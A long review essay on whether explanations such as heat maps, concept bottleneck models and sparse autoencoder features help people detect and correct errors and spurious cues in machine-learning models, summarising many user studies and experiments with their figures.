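The biased models did much more harm than the standard ones did good. Heat maps reduced that harm only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points). Given these averages, a model with heat maps would do more harm than good overall if it were biased in more than about a third of cases.

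With a heat map of this kind, the clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, infer that the model is responding to bone density, realise that this indicates age, and conclude that age is driving the prediction of pneumonia. Many participants had little reason to look for such a bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patIents' demographics.

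A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the bones look old" would probably have been easier to reject. But the experiment didn't test explanations in words, and the melanoma studies didn't test a deliberately biased model, so the results can't show how much of the failure came from the format. Image-based explanations are more common, at least for skin cancer. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers with explanations, of which 17 used images and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

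### Why a familiar reason can mislead

Explanations in an expert's own terms also have a weakness, because those terms usually name only good reasons for a decision. Chanda and colleagues point out that skin cancer models can pick up on rulers and surgical marks in the photographs, but neither is on their system's list of features. If the lines on a ruler triggered the detector for white lines, the clinician would read that the model had found a recognized sign of melanoma. She might still notice that the outline was in the wrong place, but she couldn't detect the problem from the words alone.

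An explanation can expose errors only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives a plausible reason for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a plausible reason is right is then

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81.

A plausible reason should hardly change the overseer's mind, because it raises the chance that the answer is right by only one percentage point. If only 50% of the wrong answers came with a plausible reason, that chance would be 88%, and the reason would be useful evidence. Someone who sees only the explanation can't tell which of these situations she is in. If she trusts answers more when the explanation sounds plausible, her trust will rise in both situations, whether the answer is right or wrong.

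Psychological biases may also lead people to trust a model too much when they are given an explanation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) links over-reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which an explanation makes people overestimate how well they understand a model. It also cites evidence that explanations can reinforce confirmation bias and let misconceptions persist.

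People may also look less carefully when they agree with a model. In the 2025 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues tracked where dermatologists looked. When the dermatologists saw only the system's diagnosis, their eyes paused an average of 14.2 times on images where they agreed with it and 19.6 times where they disagreed. When the system also gave reasons, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Difficult images probably cause both more disagreement and more looking, so agreement itself may not have shortened the search. But if it did, a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis would make the dermatologist less likely to find the evidence against it.

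### Cues nobody warned them about

Spurious cues are harder to find when people haven't been told what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues to training images and confirmed that models trained on them relied on the cues. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution (which includes most heat maps), concept activation (which includes TCAV), and rankings of the training examples that mattered most to an answer.

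None of the explanation methods was effective when users didn't know in advance which cue the model relied on, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Concept activation fails in this case because users choose which concepts to test, and they would test for blur only if they already suspected it. Feature attribution also sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on a cue.

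*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It introduces a metric for how well different kinds of explanation do this, but doesn't test whether people notice the cues. An explanation could contain evidence of a cue that the reader still misses. A hospital, for example, usually has only one model, and no copy without the cue whose explanations it could compare.

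A method that discovers concepts automatically doesn't require anyone to suspect the cue first, but its output may still not help people identify the cue. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested whether people could work out which attributes of synthetic images a model used. Some saw automatically discovered concepts, and others saw counterfactuals, which are altered images that show what would change the model's output. Neither group did significantly better than people given a simple baseline that relied only on the model's outputs. People had trouble interpreting the discovered concepts and couldn't identify the relevant attributes from them.

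Even an obvious cue may not bother people. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, together with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. The explanation was five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, so whatever they had in common was what the AI had used. If all five showed someone close to the tracks, for instance, the AI had used distance.

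In some trials, all five photographs also had the same background as the original, which suggested that the AI was using the scenery. In others, the background varied. An instruction video had warned participants that photographs that were too similar raised doubts about whether the AI would work on other images. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five | Varied |
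|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rewarded the AI for using the three relevant features but didn't penalise it for using the background. For 40 of the 59 participants, average ratings for the same and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred varied ones. When the distances varied, participants as a group gave higher ratings to the same background. An unchanging background is most worrying in that case, because it suggests that the AI has learned to recognise the background instead of the danger.

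Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, whether the features they saw were relevant to danger, and ignored the background because it wasn't. The ratings could also mean that participants noticed the repeated background but still thought the AI had done its job on that photograph. They might have been more critical if asked whether the AI would work at another railway. The participants were novices, and a safety engineer might be more alert to the problem.

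### When the explanation itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly, which users usually can't verify. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. The study showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted that stretch. The lines didn't stand for anything, so participants couldn't rely on familiar concepts.

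For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Each participant practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Highlighting on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
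| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given an explanation that was 70% correct did hardly better than guessing, and even a fully correct one helped only some of them. The comparison between fully correct and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive, so we can't tell how small an error makes an explanation less helpful.

People were also poor judges of whether they had understood. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of the 55% group and 59% of the group with correct highlighting. Ratings of the explanations were related to performance only in the group whose highlighting was fully correct. An overseer who feels she understands a model may therefore understand it no better than one who doesn't feel that way, particularly if her tool is inaccurate.

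People can also predict a model's answers without understanding the model. When the highlighting was fully correct, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but only 12 of them could describe the rule. Some of the others may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

The experiment didn't test whether people could catch errors, because the simulated AI never made any. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately. That would be closer to oversight, where the most valuable explanation may be one that accurately describes the AI's bad reasoning.

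### Help with reading an explanation

If people misread explanations, a chatbot that answers their questions might help. Kruschel and colleagues tested this with 42 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. The model adds up separate contributions from factors such as temperature and time of day, and shows each contribution as a graph. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data so that it made noticeable mistakes. Its graphs included implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds.

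This is a favourable case for familiar concepts, because anyone can see what is wrong with that graph. Participants beat the model, with predictions off by an average of 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to pick out the conditions in which the model was most wrong, they were right about a third of the time, twice as often as by guessing. But they all had the graphs and had all practised on 16 cases with feedback on the model's errors, so they might have done as well without the graphs, using the feedback or common sense.

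Half the participants could ask the chatbot about the graphs, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers. The two groups did about equally well on every measure. These results are preliminary and the sample was small. The reported test implies a 95% interval for the chatbot's effect from about 10 bikes better to 15 bikes worse, so the chatbot could still have a moderate effect in either direction. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had.

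A chatbot may be more useful if it also corrects misreadings. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees understood what an explanation showed but often inferred things it didn't show. After learning that a factor had lowered an applicant's score, several concluded that increasing that factor would raise the score. The explanation didn't support this, because it described the factor's current effect and not what would happen if the factor changed. Further explanations often didn't correct the mistake, and some people took them as confirmation.

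The researchers then tested 316 people online. One explanation listed how much each factor had contributed to a score, and the other used curves to show how the score would change if one factor changed. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

| Earlier help | Recognised unanswerable questions (contributions) | Recognised unanswerable questions (curves) |
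|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot pointed out what the explanation couldn't show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also provided an explanation that could | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on questions the explanation could answer, with accuracy on contributions rising from 67.6% to 80.4%. This suggests they had learned the explanation's limits, and hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" after repeatedly hearing that it couldn't answer their question. Knowing those limits would help an overseer avoid drawing false conclusions about a model, although the study didn't test whether it helps her catch a wrong score.

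### The cost of checking

Baer and colleagues note, however, that explanations have reduced over-reliance in some studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason in their 2023 paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of being right. When checking is hardly easier than doing the task, people skip it and accept the answer. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check.

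The argument can be put as a rough formula. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance that the model is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose a model misgrades 10% of knees and each error costs an hour of work later. A check that takes two minutes and reveals 60% of errors saves 3.6 minutes on average, so it is worth making. Rereading the whole image takes five minutes and reveals 90% of errors, which saves 5.4 minutes, so after subtracting the effort it is worth less than the quick check. A two-minute study of a heat map that reveals only 10% of errors saves 0.6 minutes, and a busy radiologist would be right to ignore it.

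This argument fits several of the results. A person can find a fault in the bike model by glancing at the wind graph. A clinician looking at a heat map of a chest X-ray has to make several inferences before she can object. Named features save a dermatologist little effort, because she has to examine the same lesion to confirm them. By the same argument, shorter explanations should help more. If confirming one finding takes 20 seconds, confirming ten takes 200, which is longer than a three-minute diagnosis from scratch. This may partly explain why the melanoma system did better when it showed only its most confident reason.

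But an easy check is useful only if it helps show whether the answer is right. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, regardless of how the AI found it. In knee grading, confirming that a bone spur is in the image doesn't prove that the grade is right. Some checks of a knee's grade are decisive, though. For example, a normal joint space rules out a grade of 3.

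## Does a concept's label mean what the expert takes it to mean?

A radiologist can use a normal joint space to rule out a grade of 3 only if the model's value for "joint space narrowing" means what she thinks. In most concept bottleneck models (CBMs), this value is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, so it can also carry information about the answer that the concept's name doesn't cover, which is called leakage.

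Suppose a CBM has to distinguish two species of sparrow that both have striped chests. The true value of "striped chest" is 1 for both, so it should be no help. But the concept encoder might output 0.61 for the first species and 0.72 for the second, and the predictor might then compute

score = 20 × (striped chest − 0.665)

and choose the second species if the score is above zero.

| Bird in the photograph | Striped chest | Score | Probability of second species | Output |
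|---|---|---|---|---|
| First species | 0.61 | −1.1 | 0.25 | first (right) |
| Second species | 0.72 | 1.1 | 0.75 | second (right) |
| First species, after an edit | 1 | 6.7 | 0.999 | second (wrong) |

An overseer who sees stripes on the first bird replaces 0.61 with 1. Her correction is true, but it makes the model confidently misclassify a bird it had classified correctly, because only the difference between 0.61 and 0.72 separated the two species. If each species appears in half the photographs, correcting the value for every photograph lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

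Joint training favours such codes because they greatly reduce the species error while barely raising the concept error. Error is commonly measured as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the truth. If the encoder outputs 0.665 for every bird, the concept error is 0.408, and the species prediction is no better than a coin toss, with an error of 0.693. If the encoder outputs 0.61 and 0.72 instead, the average concept error rises by 0.003, while the species error falls by 0.406.

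### How researchers found leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested CBMs that graded knee X-rays from a single finding, and compared them with a predictor trained on the radiologist's recorded value for that finding. If a CBM's grade depends only on the finding, the CBM shouldn't do much better than the predictor. Depending on the finding, the predictor's typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 grades, but the jointly trained CBMs were off by only 0.44 to 0.50. A joint CBM with all ten findings was off by 0.42, so a single value carried nearly as much information about the grade as ten, whichever finding it was named after. When the encoder had learned the finding without seeing the grade, the errors were much closer to the predictor's.

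However, separate training doesn't reliably prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took a set of handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s and trained an encoder only on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both are false for every digit in the set, so the correct labels contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network predicted whether each digit was odd or even from the encoder's two probabilities with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Those probabilities depend on how far each image lies from the encoder's learned boundary for a 4 or a 5, and that distance partly reveals which digit the image shows.

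Leakage can also conceal that a concept is missing. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the CBM included only two of them. The true values of those two predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so an overseer might well have thought its two concept values fully explained the answer.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) showed how leakage affects edits. They tested models on the bird photographs and on hospital records, from which a model computed a warning score for patients. When they replaced predicted concept values with the true ones, jointly and sequentially trained models quickly got worse, while models whose predictor had learned from true values improved. Koh and colleagues had already noticed a slight decline in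 one of their jointly trained models.

### Closing the channel

Havasi and colleagues' remedy starts with "hard" concepts. The predictor learns only from zeros and ones, so it can't exploit the difference between 0.61 and 0.72. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because leakage had been making up for missing concepts and for an encoder that doesn't account for how concepts are related (an animal with fur doesn't have scales). They therefore predict each concept with the help of the ones before it, and add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. Users can leave out the side channel if an answer has to rest on the named concepts alone.

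The table shows the bird results without a side channel. The first column of numbers counts a photograph only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, low weight on concepts (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint training, higher weight (λ = 1) | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, each predicted from earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

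The way the birds were labelled suggests another explanation for the last row, which looks like a solution. Hard concepts can also leak information in principle. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one would expect.

A developer can test for leakage by checking whether irrelevant concepts predict the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. It then trains one classifier on the true values of the few most weakly correlated concepts and another on the model's values for the same concepts, and compares their F1 scores. If the model's values do much better, they contain information that the concepts' names don't cover. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces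 leakage to an assumption built into CBMs, that the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer. When they don't, the missing information can leak into the model's concept values.

### The case for keeping some leakage

That assumption rarely holds in practice, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is therefore a mistake. The paper defines leakage about the answer by the inequality

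I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is a concept's true value, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the sparrow example, the true value reveals nothing about the species and the model's value reveals it completely, which is one bit of leakage if the species are equally common.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list leaves out, and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that an edit changes. The sparrow model fails because its extra information is in the number that the overseer overwrites. A "hybrid" CBM can avoid this by storing the extra information in separate, unnamed values that edits don't change.

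To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list of bird concepts from 112 to 22. A CBM with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and a hybrid with 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the named concepts about as well, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the CBM.

Even when the information is stored separately, the predictor may ignore the named concepts. Large hybrids with only 22 concepts hardly responded to edits after ordinary joint training. The successful hybrid had an extra training penalty for errors in its answer when all the named concepts were set to their true values. With this penalty, it benefited from edits and stayed more accurate than the CBM with little leakage.

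Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five values with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the CBM with little leakage shared 4.3 of the five. Two such CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, so the hybrid seems to use the named concepts much as that CBM does. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

These results are good evidence that leakage and useful edits are compatible, at least when a program supplies the correct values. They are less reassuring for an overseer who wants to know the model's reasons. The five largest weights don't show the combined contribution of the 500 unnamed values, which presumably account for the extra 26 points of accuracy. If a hospital's model relied on pacemakers, the information about them would be in those unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to rebut the worry about such shortcuts, because any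 neural network can learn them. That is true, but catching shortcuts is one of the main reasons to give an overseer concepts.

The paper also argues that when concepts are missing, even a CBM without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. I(Y; X | C) may be large then, because the input X contains relevant information that the concepts lack. But the CBM's answer still follows from the values on the list, so an overseer can trace a mistake to them. With a hybrid, she would at least need to know how often the unnamed values determine the answer. In Havasi and colleagues' design, she can check this by comparing the model's answers with and without the side channel.

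### Birds photographed from behind

Even without leakage, a label can mislead because of how people annotated the training data. In the bird dataset, an online worker marked the features in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues then used a majority vote to give all photographs of a species the same labels. A sparrow photographed from behind is therefore labeled as having a striped breast if most photographs of its species show one. If males and females look different, the less photographed sex is labeled with the other's features.

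Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of values. Counting only labels the workers were sure of raised this to about 84%, so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. The original labels also contain errors. For example, one worker described a bird's body and tail from a photograph that showed only its head.

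When concept labels are assigned by species, a model can get every concept right without detecting any of them, by recognising the species and outputting that species' list of concepts. This may have happened in the last row of Havasi and colleagues' results, where the model got all 112 concepts right about as often as it got the species right.

Labeling concepts by species also makes edits look more useful than they would be in practice. Each species has its own combination of the 112 values, so an oracle that enters them all has identified the species. A person can enter only what she sees. If the breast is hidden and she sets "striped breast" to 0, this may lower the predictor's score for every species with a striped breast.

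To estimate how accurately a model could identify birds from visible features alone, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used CBMs score above 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and photographs show differences too fine for yes-or-no labels to capture. But the gap is large enough to question where the CBMs' additional accuracy comes from.

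Much of the species information in the concept values seems to come from other parts of the picture. When the researchers redesigned the encoder to compute each concept from a small patch of the photograph, a probe's accuracy at predicting species from the concept values fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, models trained on concept labels assigned by species often used the bird's head to predict features of its body, wings and tail. The researchers also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, and found that its concept values barely changed when they covered the relevant body part. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2021, when heat maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, but they cautioned that heat maps may not be a suitable way to check this.

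*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses these labels, along with a second dataset that labels 50 kinds of animal in the same way. Skirzyński and colleagues list the ten datasets that CBM papers use most, and mark six as having noisy concept labels and eight as having subjective concepts. The knee dataset is better in one respect. Its labels describe individual X-rays, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

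### Information the model has but doesn't use

Even when a label fits every case, the model may not use the concept it names, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Suppose a model's grade for a knee depends on two activations, h₁ and h₂, only through 2h₁ + h₂, while a probe for bone spurs computes h₁ − 2h₂. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 2 from h₂ raises the probe's reading by 5 but changes the grade by 2 − 2 = 0. The probe could detect spurs perfectly even though the grade doesn't depend on its reading.

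An accurate probe may also have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Researchers check for this with a control task, training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For X-rays, they could toss a coin for each patient, give all of that patient's images the resulting label, and test the probe on further images of the same patients. The model can't contain the result of the coin toss, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe's capacity to memorise each patient's label. A score of 90% on bone spurs is weak evidence that the probe found the answer in the activations if the control probe scores 88%, and much stronger evidence if it scores 55%.

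A control task doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, though. Testing that requires an edit, like those to the Othello network's board. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of edit. Setting a concept to its true value corrects a single case, whereas setting it to the same value in every case shows how much the concept affects the answers on average. An edit of the second kind along the spur probe's direction would reveal an effect of zero.

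*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this sort. The model is built on CLIP and turns both the image and the name of each possible class into concept values. It multiplies the two values for each concept, and only the five largest products count towards a class's score. The model correctly classified 81.7% of images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows its accuracy when the researchers kept or removed three of the concepts that contributed to a prediction.

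| | The top three | Three chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Kept only these | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| Removed these | 12.9% | 47.8% |

The concepts the model displays as its reasons evidently drive its answers, as expected when the score is a sum of five contributions. But the test would give the same result if somebody renamed every concept, so it can't show that the names are right.

### When two vocabularies can be translated

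Barbiero and colleagues offer a precise account of what it takes for names to be right. They call a model m interpretable to a person if two routes lead to the same result. She can let the model compute its answer and translate that into her terms, or translate the model's inputs into her terms and work out the answer herself. If τ is the translation and h is her own reasoning, the requirement is

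τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Nobody could check this for every possible image, since even at 10 × 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so someone could check them all. But that is enough only if the answer depends on those yes-or-no values alone, which would not be true if there were leakage.

A translation is sound if the old word and the new one apply to the same objects. "Red" can be translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum" ("one"), because a red zero is red but isn't a one. By this standard, a model's value for an undescribed bone texture can't be soundly translated as "sclerosis" (hardened bone) if some knees have the texture without the hardening.

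A model can reach the right answer even when its concept labels are wrong. For example, a model with Latin labels might have to decide whether a digit is even. Shown a zero, it outputs "nulla: no, unum: yes" and concludes "par" ("even"). The model uses "unum" (Latin for "one") to mean zero and "nulla" ("zero") to mean one, so it has identified the digit correctly. An overseer who knew Latin would think that it had mistaken the zero for a one and then called one even. If she changed "nulla" to yes and "unum" to no, the model would treat the digit as a one and wrongly conclude that it was odd.

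The overseer can't detect the swap from the model's answers, because they are all correct. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that choosing the right translation takes additional information. Here, someone could use a probe with labelled zeros and ones to learn which value goes with which digit, then exchange the names. Marconato and colleagues' imagined knobs would also work, since the overseer would see "unum" rise as she turned the knob for zero.

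### Shuffling the names

Shi and colleagues tested whether the concept names in their model were attached to the right values. An object detector had marked which concepts were present in each photograph. The researchers moderately increased the model's values for those concepts and reran it. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds.

Raising some of the values might have helped regardless of which ones were raised, so the researchers also shuffled which value each name referred to. Each photograph still got the same number of edits, but the increase for "striped" might go to the value for "long beak". With the names shuffled, accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet, slightly lower than without edits, and only 53.54% on the birds. The benefit therefore depended on matching the names to the values, and a model with arbitrary names would have failed this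 test.

The size of the benefit is harder to interpret because the edits may have given away the answer. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts that a language model had listed for the photograph's true class. If the researchers labelled the test images the same way, a marked concept also hinted at the class, and shuffling the names would have removed that hint along with the meaning. Another result suggests that such a hint helps a lot. When the researchers deleted the values of all concepts the detector hadn't searched for, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, even though they hadn't corrected any concepts.

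The names also fit only approximately. For 60 of the bird concepts, GPT-4o judged that the named feature appeared in 67% of the photographs with the highest values, compared with 31% of randomly chosen photographs.

The kind of edit also mattered. Replacing all the model's values with the detector's zeros and ones lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 49.4%. Shi and colleagues point out that this discards how strongly each concept was present, gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and counts everything the detector missed as absent. Larger increases also lowered accuracy, to 77.3% at four times the moderate amount. An overseer can say whether a chest is striped, but she can't know how large a number the model needs to use that information correctly, so the developer has to find the right size by testing and build it into the controls.

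## Can a model be corrected without naming the flaw?

A successful concept edit corrects one answer, but a chest X-ray classifier that treats pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart will repeat the mistake with the next patient who has a pacemaker. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) calls a correction to one answer a local edit and a change in how the model treats every case a global edit.

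One way to make a global edit is to name the flaw ("it uses pacemakers") and remove whatever in the model matches the name. Another is to collect X-rays on which the flaw causes wrong answers and train the model on them. Someone has to choose those X-rays, so the second way may also need concepts from the overseer, even though it seems not to.

### Deleting features that a person has read

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT for cases where no training example exposes the flaw. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this data, so a classifier that had learned gender instead of profession would make no mistakes on it.

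In SHIFT, the researchers first estimated how much the classifier's answers depended on each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, which left 67 to read. For each one, they looked at the passages in a large text collection that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including one that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They set the 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same biographies.

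The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
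| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers had planned to delete neurons in the same way, but they could make sense of almost none of them. Instead, they had a program choose the neurons using gender labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT never uses. The result was still much worse than SHIFT's, so readable units made a difference here. When choosing features, human judgement did at least as well as a program that used those labels.

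However, the people who read the features had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the problem. Marks and colleagues say the method works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. Nothing in the procedure requires that knowledge, but this experiment didn't test whether a reader without it would have deleted the same features.

Lee and colleagues worry that a feature found in such one-sided data may do something different in other data, so deleting it might not remove the bias. In work they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. SHIFT's deletions did work on test biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The researchers had interpreted the features using general text instead of the biased biographies, which may have helped.

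### Deletion needs retraining

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) also applied SHIFT to two larger models. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Features deleted | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
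| Features deleted, then retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* offers a convenient way to compare the models. That paper (2024) automates SHIFT and scores a deletion by how much of the possible gain in accuracy it achieves:

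score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

Deletion alone achieves 86% of the possible gain in overall accuracy on professions for Pythia-70M, but only 13% and 25% for the two Gemma models. After retraining, all three models score at least 96%.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deletion can fall short. The concepts that remain may carry some of the deleted information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it can't do the task without them. The second fits the Gemma results better. Deletion brought the gender figure down to 52% and 53%, so little information about gender was left, but the classifier had never learned to give the remaining evidence enough weight.

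Concept bottleneck probing, an alternative to SHIFT, doesn't require anyone to name the flaw. It classifies a biography only by how closely the model's activations on it match a set of chosen concepts. Someone has to choose the concepts, but that person can list good reasons for an answer without guessing which bad ones the model has learned. On the largest model, this worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining.

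Yin and colleagues' comparison of running times excludes the time spent reading features. Their method finds the features to inspect about eight times faster than SHIFT on the largest model, but a person still has to read 59 of them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI judge to read the features instead. The judge sees chest X-rays with one feature's active areas highlighted, and scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a spurious cue). Its instructions list chest drains, pacemakers, image borders and printed text as examples of spurious cues. People now apply their knowledge by writing the instructions rather than reading each feature, although the judge may also flag cues that aren't on the list.

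### Pruning concepts from a list

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes global edits easier because its concepts already have names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues convert a trained network into a CBM by finding a direction for each concept, as TCAV does, or by taking directions from CLIP's text encoder. A user can then prune a concept by setting its weight for a class to zero in the CBM's linear predictor.

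Suppose the weights for "keyboard" are 3 for cat, 2 for keys and 1 for desk, because every keyboard in the training photographs had a cat beside it. Pruning "cat" halves the total weight, so the model may choose another class even when keys are plainly visible. One remedy is to restore the old total by scaling the remaining weights up to 4 and 2. In ten tests with a known spurious concept, pruning alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Training on examples from the new setting reached 85.9%.

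Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers then pruned models without being told what was wrong with them. In each of nine scenarios, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. On average, they removed between three and four of them in 34 seconds.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Pruned at random | 60.4% | 74.1% |
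| Pruned by users | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Pruned by a program that tested each choice | 74.0% | 74.7% |

The replication column comes from Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They confirmed most of the original claims but not the one about editing. Pruning a known spurious concept changed accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and pruning by users did slightly worse than random pruning. Even the program, which removed whichever concept's removal hurt accuracy least, made the models worse. The replicated models were already much more accurate before pruning, so they may not have relied on the spurious concepts enough for pruning to help. If so, users removed concepts that looked suspicious but did no harm, which would explain why accuracy fell by nine points.

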